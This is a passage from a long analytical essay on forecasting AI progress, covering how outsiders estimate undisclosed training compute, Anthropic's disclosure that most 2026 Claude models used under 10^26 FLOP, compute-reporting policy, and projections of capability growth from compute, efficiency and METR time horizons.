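The published pairs raise a difficulty for METR's explanation. At 3.6 AECI points for every 0.01 of loss, the fall in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have raised the score by 50 points, but it rose by only 27. Slower progress in using output tokens can't account for the missing 23 points, because even with no progress the score would have risen by the full 50. OpenAI's models would have had to get much worse at using output tokens, which is hard to believe. More probably, lower loss is worth fewer points than the comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 suggests. OpenAI may have improved its later training between those two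 models, which would make the effect of loss look larger than it was. The intervals on the public scores are also wide enough that GPT-4.5's true lead over GPT-4o could be only about 4 points. The fall in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would then be worth about 21 points, leaving 6 for better use of output tokens. METR's explanation could therefore be right, but only if loss affects capability less than the 3.6-point rate implies.

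### What a plot against compute would add

Both companies plot loss against dates, so their charts can't show whether a model improved through more compute or better methods. Raschka has asked for charts with pretraining compute on the horizontal axis. On such a chart, models trained with the same methods and increasing compute would lie along one falling curve. A model trained with a better method would fall below that curve, and its horizontal distance from the curve would be the gain in algorithmic efficiency.

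Without such a chart, no one can confidently convert the fall in loss into effective compute. A rough calculation with three possible values for the unknown floor shows how wide the range is. It uses the Chinchilla form of the scaling law with the refitted exponent of about 0.178, which may not be right for OpenAI's models or its code.

| Assumed floor | Growth in effective compute needed to lower loss from 0.904 to 0.761 |
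|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5-fold |
| 0.5 | 12-fold |
| 0.6 | 36-fold |

With a floor of 0.5, growth in compute explains the entire fall in loss if OpenAI used 12 times as much compute for GPT-6.2 Astra as for GPT-4o. If it used only three times as much, better methods must have made each unit of compute about four times as effective. Further progress would depend on buying more chips in the first case and on discovering better methods in the second.

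If the chart included a few smaller runs made with each year's methods, it would help to locate the floor and show whether the gains grow with scale.

Kaplan gives one piece of this information for Anthropic. Kaplan thinks better algorithms have accounted for most recent progress, which makes total training compute a much poorer guide to capability than pretraining loss. If so, Anthropic's newer models would lie increasingly far below any curve fitted to its older ones.

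Even a complete chart of this kind would place GPT-4o and o3 at almost the same height, although their AECI scores differ by 22 points. To project the capabilities of finished models, forecasters would also need to know how much compute each company uses for RL, how capability grows with RL compute on a given base model, and how many output tokens the model generates in the tests.

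## Estimating training figures that companies do not publish

The loss charts from OpenAI and Anthropic leave out training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. They can multiply a model's parameters by its training tokens, count the chips that trained it, or work backwards from its price, speed or test scores. For a closed model, every method needs at least one number that the company also keeps secret, so the forecaster has to guess it. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina, Our World in Data, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's indirect estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more.

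### Parameters and tokens

If a developer publishes the number of active parameters (N) and training tokens (D), C = 6ND gives the pretraining compute directly. Meta's Llama 4 Scout has 17 billion active parameters, and *Slowdown After 2028* notes that Meta disclosed a training set of 40 trillion tokens, so its pretraining compute was about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 109 billion of its parameters would overestimate the compute by more than a factor of six.

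For a closed model, the forecaster has to guess the size, N, and assume a number of tokens per parameter, r. Since D = rN, the formula becomes C = 6rN², and the compute estimate grows with the square of the guessed size. If the model is half as large as the forecaster thinks, the estimate is four times too high.

The ratio of training tokens to parameters is also uncertain. Vladimir Nesov's LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) uses 120 tokens per active parameter. It starts from the ratio of about 40 that Meta reported as best for a large dense model in its Llama 3 report, then triples it, as a study of mixture-of-experts models suggests for models with eight times as many total parameters as active ones. For a model with 450 billion active parameters, a ratio of 120 implies 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, while Chinchilla's ratio of 20 implies 2.4 × 10²⁵.

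Training compute can't be inferred from the size of an overtrained model. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* gives the example of Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, which are the same size. Meta trained the first on 2 trillion tokens and the second on 15 trillion, so compute rose more than sevenfold.

### Chips, speed and time

The hardware method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

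C = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that goes into useful training work. For a frontier model of 2026, Nesov assumes 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% utilisation for three months (7.9 million seconds):

200,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (7.9 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The calculation is simple, but its four inputs are all estimates. Nesov estimates the number of chips from electrical power. A leading AI company had perhaps 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Nesov guesses that 300 megawatts of it, enough for 200,000 H100s, was used for one pretraining run.

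A chip's speed depends on the number format. An H100 performs twice as many operations a second in FP8, which stores each number in 8 bits, as in BF16, which uses 16. Nesov assumes that developers now pretrain in FP8, because Nvidia designed its newer Rubin chip to run 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, up from twice as fast on earlier chips. This is reasonable, but Nesov is inferring what AI companies did in 2025 from what a supplier expected them to want later.

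The table shows how far each input could plausibly move the result. The alternatives are illustrative.

| Input | Nesov's assumption | Alternative | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the run | 200,000 | 50,000 | 4 times lower |
| Number format | FP8 | BF16 | 2 times lower |
| Utilisation | 40% | 30% to 50% | 1.3 times lower to 1.25 times higher |
| Length of the run | 3 months | 6 weeks to 4 months | 2 times lower to 1.3 times higher |

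Using low values for every input gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the run, about a twentieth of the original estimate, while using high values for utilisation and run length gives 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, less than twice the estimate. The estimate could be too high by a much larger factor than it could be too low because the method starts from the chips a company could have put into one run, and companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers.

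A wrong assumption about the number format can also distort the estimated growth rate. Nesov's series begins with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 2023, based on rumours that GPT-4 was trained on 20,000 to 25,000 A100 chips, which do not support FP8. The 2026 figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP assumes FP8 and is 62 times higher, which is growth of 4 times a year. If developers were still using BF16 in 2026, the increase is 31-fold, or 3.1 times a year.

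A known budget allows a rougher version of the same calculation. Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick (quoted by the programmer Willison) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $30 million and an H100 costs $2 an hour, the budget covers 15 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, that is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in BF16 or 4 × 10²⁵ in FP8.

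### What belongs in the total

Two people with perfect records could still report different training compute figures for the same model. One might leave out RL, which is no longer a negligible share. They might also treat synthetic data differently. If a model with 1 trillion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of training text, at two operations per parameter per token, generation alone takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This could be counted toward the new model, the old one, or neither. There is similar ambiguity about how to count compute for the teacher in distillation, failed runs, and the small experiments that led to the final recipe.

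Nesov suspects that both OpenAI and Anthropic also resume pretraining on older base models. A compute figure for such a model might cover only the latest stretch of training or all of its training from the start. Forecasters need the total to estimate what it would take to build the model from scratch, but may need the figure for the latest stretch to estimate how quickly the company can produce another model.

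### Price and output speed

The price a company charges for a model can help estimate the model's size, because price reflects running cost and running cost depends on size. Nesov gives the price of Claude Opus 4.6 as $5 per million input tokens. The other figures in this example are invented. If 70% of the price is profit, processing a million tokens costs $1.50, which pays for half an hour on a chip that rents for $3 an hour. At 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and 60% utilisation, the chip performs 5.4 × 10¹⁸ operations in that half hour. Each token takes two operations per active parameter, so the model would have 2.7 trillion active parameters.

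If 90% of the price is profit, the same calculation gives 0.9 trillion parameters. If utilisation is also 30% instead of 60%, it gives 0.45 trillion. The estimated size has then fallen sixfold at the same price, and the estimate of training compute has fallen 36-fold because it depends on the square of the size.

Output speed puts an upper limit on a model's size. To generate text, chips must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory, which takes longer for a larger model. From his hardware estimates, Nesov expected a model of GPT-4.5's generation to have about 7.2 trillion total parameters. On the servers OpenAI probably had at the time, one pass through the memory would take about 68 milliseconds. If each pass produced three tokens (by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them together), users would see at most 44 tokens a second. If GPT-4.5 ran faster than that, it was probably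 smaller. But the limit applies to total parameters, while training compute depends on the active ones. A slow model also isn't necessarily large, since it may be running on old or busy machines.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* faces the same difficulty in estimating what it takes to serve AI models. It says outsiders know little about the architecture of closed frontier models, and it uses the open model Kimi K2.6 for its calculations. It warns that the results depend on the choice of model, the number format and the settings for guessing tokens ahead.

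### Working backwards from test scores

When no hardware or price clues exist, a forecaster can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the formula capability = k × ln(C) + b, where C is training compute and b reflects algorithmic efficiency. GPT-5 is 1.05 above GPT-4 on that scale. With k at 0.168, GPT-5 would have needed about 520 times as much compute as GPT-4 if OpenAI's methods had not improved at all. If b instead rose at the paper's average rate for the 2.4 years between the two models, GPT-5 would have needed only about 7 times as much. Both estimates fit the scores equally well, so the result depends on the forecaster's assumption about efficiency.

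This kind of imputation is harmless if the result is labeled as effective compute. It becomes circular when someone treats the result as actual compute and uses it to predict benchmark scores. The estimate came from the scores, so it will reproduce them, and the close match is not evidence about whether compute predicts capability. Similarly, if a forecaster studying efficiency growth fills in missing compute by assuming that efficiency triples every year, a regression on the filled-in data will tend to produce that same rate.

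### Under 10²⁶ FLOP

Anthropic provided a rare test of these methods in December 2026. When Kaplan published the company's loss curve, Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind its models. According to 机器之心, McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and in many cases much less. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports the same figure from Kaplan's post. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread about the disclosure, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes RL and the rest of post-training.

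The statement covers most of Anthropic's released models from one year, not its stronger internal ones. A sizeable minority of the released models could therefore be above the threshold, and the statement gives no figure for any particular model. Because it describes single training runs, it presumably leaves out failed runs, experiments and the compute that other models used to write synthetic data.

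Nesov, replying in the same thread, thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions, and that Opus 5.5 probably is too. The models below the line would then include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5. This reading fits the remark about the frontier, because some of those models were among the strongest available when they were released.

Even so, the disclosure contradicted Nesov's earlier estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Opus 4 series, or about 50,000 H100s running in FP8. To get below 10²⁶, Nesov first tried cutting the compute fourfold. At a constant number of tokens per parameter, that halves the model's size and roughly halves the cost of running it. But Anthropic's profit margin would then be higher than the margins Nesov was trying to match, unless utilisation when serving customers was around 0.3 instead of the 0.6 to 0.7 Nesov had assumed.

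Nesov settled on several smaller corrections: training in BF16, about 25,000 H100s, utilisation of perhaps 0.4 in serving, 60 tokens per parameter instead of 120, and 450 billion active parameters instead of 650 billion. Multiplying the new parameter and token counts gives 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and multiplying the new chip count, speed and time gives 8 × 10²⁵.

Agreement among the three methods is poor evidence for an estimate, because each has an input that the forecaster can adjust until the results match. The two new results agree, but the old ones did too. With 650 billion parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, the first method gave 3 × 10²⁶, the same as the hardware method, and the price also looked right.

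Nesov also lowered two estimates for models that the disclosure may not cover. Nesov assumes the Fable 5 figure for the sake of argument.

| Model | Earlier estimate (FLOP) | After the disclosure (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 series | 3 × 10²⁶ | 7–8 × 10²⁵ |
| Largest Claude models of 2026 (Mythos 5, Fable 5) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Model whose pretraining Anthropic delayed to January 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |

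All three estimates fell about fourfold, but McCandlish's disclosure required only the first reduction. The other two assume that the same mistakes run through the whole series, which is likely but has no direct evidence. Because McCandlish gave an upper limit, the disclosure can rule out estimates that are too high but not ones that are now too low. If some Opus models used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the revised figure is still several times too large.

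Applying the correction to other companies would also be a mistake. The disclosure doesn't cover OpenAI or Google, and Anthropic may have used unusually little compute in individual runs.

### Why a fourfold error can matter so much or so little

From test scores and loss, a forecaster can estimate at most a model's effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency. A forecaster who overestimates the training compute by a factor of four will therefore underestimate the efficiency by the same factor, and can't detect the error from the model's performance.

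Suppose that a company trained a model with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years ago, and that its newest model has 144 times as much effective compute. (These numbers are invented.) An outsider estimates that the new model took 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 16 times as much as the old one. This estimate implies that efficiency rose 9-fold, so compute grew 4-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold. In fact, the company used 10²⁶ FLOP, so compute rose 4-fold and efficiency 36-fold, which is 2-fold and 6-fold a year. The table shows how much effective compute would grow over the next two years under each set of rates.

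| What happens next | Outsider's rates | True rates |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and efficiency both keep their past growth | 144-fold | 144-fold |
| Compute growth falls to 1.5-fold a year | 20-fold | 81-fold |
| Compute stops growing | 9-fold | 36-fold |
| Efficiency growth falls to 1.5-fold a year | 36-fold | 9-fold |

The first row shows why forecasters can use inaccurate compute figures for years without harming their forecasts. As long as both trends continue, only their product matters. In the second row, the outsider expects the slowdown to increase the time to the next 144-fold gain from 2 years to 3.3, but it actually takes only 2.3. In the last row, the outsider is too optimistic instead.

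Overstating every model's training compute by the same factor does less harm, since the error cancels out of the growth rates. But it can lead a forecaster to think that a company already trains with all the chips it has, and so to miss how much larger its next run could be. The 200,000 H100s in Nesov's calculation could deliver about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, even in BF16. If a company with that many chips has been using 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP per training run, it could make its next run about eight times larger without buying more, provided that it can spare the chips from other work.

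Compute growth may well slow. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But additions to that capacity have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total's growth rate will gradually fall towards 2.5-fold as well.

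The leading companies have so far increased their computing power faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably still use less than half of the world's AI compute. They could take much more within a few years, and after that their growth would depend on how fast the industry can build chips and data centres.

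If that happens, the middle rows of the table are the relevant ones. The true rates may then be a little too optimistic, because researchers need compute to find better methods. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that compute is perhaps still the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and RL use so much of it. But Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on a single run, even with no limit on the pace of its research. That would require efficiency to keep growing quickly while compute per run stayed constant, as in the third row.

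### Who sees the figures

Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* draws on Epoch AI's database of more than 3,700 models and marks the few compute figures that came from developers. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, adds that half of the models are missing from the chart because researchers can't estimate their training compute even roughly. A separate timeline of the leading models has no figures from developers and almost no estimates of any kind for models from the past year, which are the ones a projection most needs.

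Companies have become less open in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) reports that companies' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. It also lists training compute among the areas where companies disclose least. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which added questions and graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

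Ritchie notes that companies have to track their training compute to comply with some AI laws, so a few regulators know things that independent researchers do not. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both impose safety obligations on developers of frontier models, which they define using a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. California counts later fine-tuning and RL towards the total. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission. But a threshold alone shows only whether a model is above or below it, which is too coarse for a projection.

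The December disclosure put several frontier models below the US compute threshold. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, and used the new figure to argue that compute alone is a poor proxy for capability. As training methods improve, equally capable models need less compute and can fall below any fixed threshold. If efficiency triples every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need 10²⁵ in about two years.

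backslashN thought this was bad news for international agreements that would monitor large computing clusters, since a smaller cluster might be enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov was less alarmed, reasoning that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the methods of 2026 have since cut the requirement threefold, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more.

### The argument over publishing

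Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina want companies to have to publish the training compute of each model. Their main reason, also given in the table of growth rates, is that compute has physical and political limits that what they call know-how does not. Chip factories, power plants and grid connections take years to build, and governments can restrict who gets chips. They compare this to the Industrial Revolution, when people could not tell how far growth would go without knowing whether it came from longer working hours or from better machines. They add that companies already have the number and could release it the same day. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* had earlier asked all machine-learning researchers to publish their training compute, partly so that others could separate the effect of scale from that of new algorithms.

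Companies mostly give competition as the reason for secrecy. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it left the model's size, hardware and training compute out of its GPT-4 technical report, and Pachocki also worried about rivals when he released the loss figures. The concern is genuine, because rivals can already test a model's capability and could use a compute figure to work out how efficient the company's methods are. The figure would also help customers and investors estimate costs. On safety, news that a frontier model took little compute may encourage others to try building one. But these reasons are strongest for precise figures on a newly released model. Regulators could ask for rounded figures after a delay, which would still help forecasters a great deal.

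If companies published only a number, some of the old problems would remain. Kevin Lacker, commenting on Ritchie's article, predicts that companies will count FLOP in different ways, and points out that an operation on an old chip is not worth the same as one on a new system. To make their figures comparable, companies would also need to state the number format, the split between pretraining and RL, and whether each figure includes earlier training and synthetic data.

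Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, as well as measures of how much AI research AI systems do and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its data and systems comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. These evaluators could check a compute figure before the company published it, or confirm a range without revealing the exact number to competitors.

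## Published projections and how they have fared

A forecaster who knows exactly how much compute a company uses for training still has to estimate how fast compute and efficiency will grow. Small differences in yearly growth rates compound, so two projections for the same year can both look reasonable and differ by a factor of thousands.

### A three-year projection

Suppose a forecaster wants to project the effective compute of a model that a company will train three years from now. If compute and efficiency both double every year, effective compute grows 4-fold a year, or 4³ = 64-fold in three years. If compute grows 4-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 12³-fold, or about 1,700-fold, in three years. If compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 10-fold, it grows 50³ = 125,000-fold.

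The table converts these totals into loss and capability. The loss column uses the refitted Chinchilla law, in which the loss above the floor is proportional to effective compute raised to the power −0.178. The capability column starts from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which measures capability on a scale where ten times the compute adds 0.39 and GPT-5 is 1.05 above GPT-4. Epoch AI puts the same two models about 24 points apart on the ECI, so a tenfold increase in effective compute adds roughly 9 ECI points.

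| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Effective compute after three years | Share of the loss above the floor that remains | Gain in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2-fold | 64 times | 48% | 16 |
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 1,728 times | 26% | 28 |
| 5-fold | 10-fold | 125,000 times | 12% | 45 |

For base models, the evidence fits the middle projection best. Compute for notable models has grown about 4-fold a year, and most loss-based estimates of efficiency growth are near 3-fold a year. Compute growth could plausibly slow to 2-fold a year if chips or money run short. Efficiency growth would then probably slow too, because some methods help only in larger training runs.

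The 10-fold rate is Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training, including RL. It is appropriate for projecting finished models but not for a scaling law for pretraining loss, so the 12% in the last row is too low.

Leaving out RL makes the middle projection too low for finished models. The best ECI score has lately risen by 14 points a year, which would add 42 points in three years. By the same conversion, that rate requires effective compute to grow about 40-fold a year. If compute itself grows 4-fold a year, better methods of every kind have to contribute the remaining 10-fold. The 10-fold figure agrees with Epoch AI's guess, but the two aren't independent because the guess is partly based on the same capability scale.

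The slowest projection is for a gain of 16 points, two thirds of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The fastest is for 45 points, nearly twice that difference. A model that much more capable should do better on most existing tests. But nobody can tell from its projected score whether it could run a research project for a month without supervision, because no model has scored that high and few tests are hard enough to distinguish such models.

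### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known projection of this kind in the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency had each grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a little over 3-fold, and that together they had raised effective compute by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He projected another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude over the four years to the end of 2027, with a best guess of 5.

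Aschenbrenner added a separate allowance for "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has. Examples are RL, tools, and time to reason before answering. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and argued that another jump of that size made it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

Although the growth rates were based on data, the last step relied on comparing models with schoolchildren. GPT-4 resembled a high-school student in an exam but was nothing like one in its ability to hold a summer job, so "another jump of the same size" could mean many things.

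By late 2026, overall capability was ahead of the schedule in Aschenbrenner's essay. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Claude Fable 5.2 an ECI of 174, which is 48 points above GPT-4. At 9 points per order of magnitude, that equals more than 5 orders of magnitude, a year before the essay's deadline. The comparison somewhat favors the essay's count, because the ECI includes the gains from unhobbling that Aschenbrenner listed separately.

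Training compute has grown more slowly than the essay assumed, at least at Anthropic. The revised outside estimate for the company's largest models of 2026 is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 1.2 orders of magnitude above GPT-4. The essay's rate of half an order of magnitude a year would have put them 1.6 orders of magnitude above it. If the estimate is right, better methods have made up for the shortfall in compute.

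The claim about AI researchers is still unresolved. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found in October 2026 that AI working entirely on its own could not yet produce major advances in the core areas of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

### Can training runs keep growing until 2030?

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) asked how large a training run could be in 2030 and left aside what the model would be able to do. It examined four limits separately:

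| Limit | Assumption for 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts in the United States | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents available for training | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
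| Latency | Minimum time for each training step | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits the size of a training run because each training step must finish before the next can begin. Within a step, data has to pass through every layer in turn and between chips. More chips can process more text per step, but they can't shorten these delays below a certain point. A run that has to finish within months therefore has a maximum size, however many chips the company buys.

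The study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times its figure for GPT-4's training compute, about the same increase in scale as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It found that power and chips were the tightest limits, and that a company would have to be willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

Nothing since has shown that such a run is impossible. But starting from 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2026, the largest run would have to grow about 4.2-fold a year to reach that size by the end of 2030, slightly faster than in the past. Chip supply is rising more slowly, with additions to world capacity growing about 2.5-fold a year. Bogaart and colleagues report signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

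Growth in capacity can differ from growth in single training runs for years at a time. Suppose a company's capacity grows 3.3-fold a year for two years, almost 11-fold in total. If the share it uses for its largest run falls from 30% to 10%, because more chips go to serving customers and running experiments, that run grows only 3.6-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Training for six months rather than three would double the size of the run without any new chips. World totals are an even less reliable guide, since they include chips in many companies and countries. About 72% of the capacity added since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

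### Projecting from dates alone

A forecaster who distrusts all these inputs can plot capability against release date and extend the line. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A line through GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025, rising by 14 points a year, reaches about 168 in November 2026. Fable 5.2 scored 174, about five months ahead of the line. However, Epoch AI had changed its scoring method in between, which typically moved scores by about a point.

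The choice of curve matters more over a longer period, because curves that agree closely for six months can be far apart after three years. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to early data on four measures of capability and tested them on later models. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date. For three of the measures, two separate straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well.

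The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and RL is easiest. The fourth, built from the WeirdML test, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not trained their models specifically for these conditions. The fourth measure also had only about a year of earlier data, so the analysis could have missed a change.

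METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, timed on skilled people, at which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not that it works for two hours. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every 7 months, or grew a little over 3-fold a year. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* gave a growth rate of about 10-fold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

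Time horizons have grown much faster than the original trend predicted. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of about 50 minutes in early 2025. Doubling every 7 months would have brought that to 2.7 hours a year later, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 14 hours in February 2026. That figure is very imprecise because the benchmark has few tasks that long. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates a horizon of around 40 hours for the next model, Claude Mythos, based on its score on another index because the benchmark's longest task takes 30 hours.

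The horizon is also shorter for work that requires higher reliability. At a success rate of 80% instead of 50%, Opus 4.6's horizon was only about one hour.

### Six methods and a forecast for January 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested whether a model's release date predicts its benchmark scores better than its pretraining compute does, after adjusting compute for overtraining. They predicted scores from each in three ways: directly, through an average of other benchmark scores, and through the model's Elo rating, which comes from people choosing the better of two anonymous answers. The two indirect methods use a straight line to link date or compute to the intermediate measure, and an S-shaped curve to link that measure to the benchmark.

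They tried all six combinations on 38 models and six benchmarks. Each time, they fitted the curves to older models and predicted how well the best of the newer ones would score. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through other benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

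Release date was the better predictor on both indirect routes, but it works only for models at the frontier. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores for all models, including weak ones, date was the worst of the measures they tried, with an error of 14.6 points against 10.2 for compute. A small model released today can be far weaker than a large one from last year, whereas the best model at each date reflects everything the field has learned and bought so far.

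For their real forecast, made in early 2025, they used release date and Elo, because companies no longer published the training compute of most frontier models, while nearly all such models had Elo ratings. They made one forecast for a simple agent, with basic tools and no special tuning, and one for the best agents built around the models. The last column shows the results of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

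| Benchmark | Agent | Forecast for January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Simple | 54% | about 74% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Best | 87% | about 81% |
| Cybench (security exercises) | Simple | 55% | – |
| Cybench | Best | 66% | about 82% |

The forecast for the best software agents was about 6 points too high, well within the method's usual error. The forecasts for simple software agents and for security were 16 to 20 points too low. The forecast score of 0.73 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which human experts score 1, is hard to check because developers have tended to report results for only some of the problems.

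Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for simple agents was too low, probably because companies were by then using RL to train models to work as agents, so the models needed less help from the surrounding software. When Pimpale and colleagues made the forecast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the software problems with their simple agent and 62% with the best one. By the end of 2025, the gap between simple agents and the best ones had shrunk to about 7 points. They had warned that their forecasts might be too low because nearly all their data came from before reasoning models.

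### When compute growth changes

A trend line of capability against release date combines the effects of more chips, better methods, more RL and longer reasoning into a single slope, so it can't be used to predict when one of them will stop contributing.

Claude Mythos appeared to make six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own index. Todd considered four explanations, all of which fit this result: chance or catching up, an unusually large increase in training compute, a general skill at long tasks that would keep producing gains, and AI that speeds up research. A single large increase in compute would bring future progress forward without making later progress faster, while the last two explanations imply further acceleration. Todd favoured chance and compute, partly because Mythos cost users about five times as much as earlier models, which suggested that it was a much larger model.

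*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, models how slower compute growth would affect AI time horizons. In the model, a longer time horizon requires more effective compute, and better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. Compute and the time horizon both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. Given these assumptions and trends, the horizon's growth rate must be proportional to that of compute, because slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress.

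Suppose compute grows 4-fold a year and the horizon doubles every 4 months, growing 64-fold in two years. If compute growth slows to 1.5-fold a year, its logarithmic growth rate falls to 29% of what it was. If the horizon's growth slows in proportion, the horizon doubles about every 14 months and grows 3.4-fold in two years. A forecast that extended the original trend by date would be too high by a factor of almost 20.

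Whitfill, Snodin and Becker applied their model to OpenAI's own projection of its future compute. In one case, the projected date for AI reaching a horizon of one month at 80% reliability was seven years later than the simple trend implied. The delay depends heavily on the assumption that algorithmic progress follows compute. Their model assumes that a software-only explosion can't happen, so its results aren't evidence against one. It also leaves out the possibility that AI replaces human research effort quickly enough to make up for slower growth in chips.

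RL may cause a separate slowdown. While RL used a small share of compute, companies could increase RL compute much faster than their total supply of chips. Once it uses a large share, it can only grow about as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons* therefore expects the 10-fold yearly growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The latest ECI scores show no sign of this yet.

### When AI speeds up the research

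All the projections in the three-year table hold the rate of efficiency growth constant. If AI does more of the research that improves AI, that rate rises. Suppose compute grows 4-fold a year, while efficiency grows 3-fold in the first year, 9-fold in the second and 81-fold in the third, so that its growth rate on a logarithmic scale doubles each year. Effective compute then grows about 140,000-fold in three years instead of 1,700-fold.

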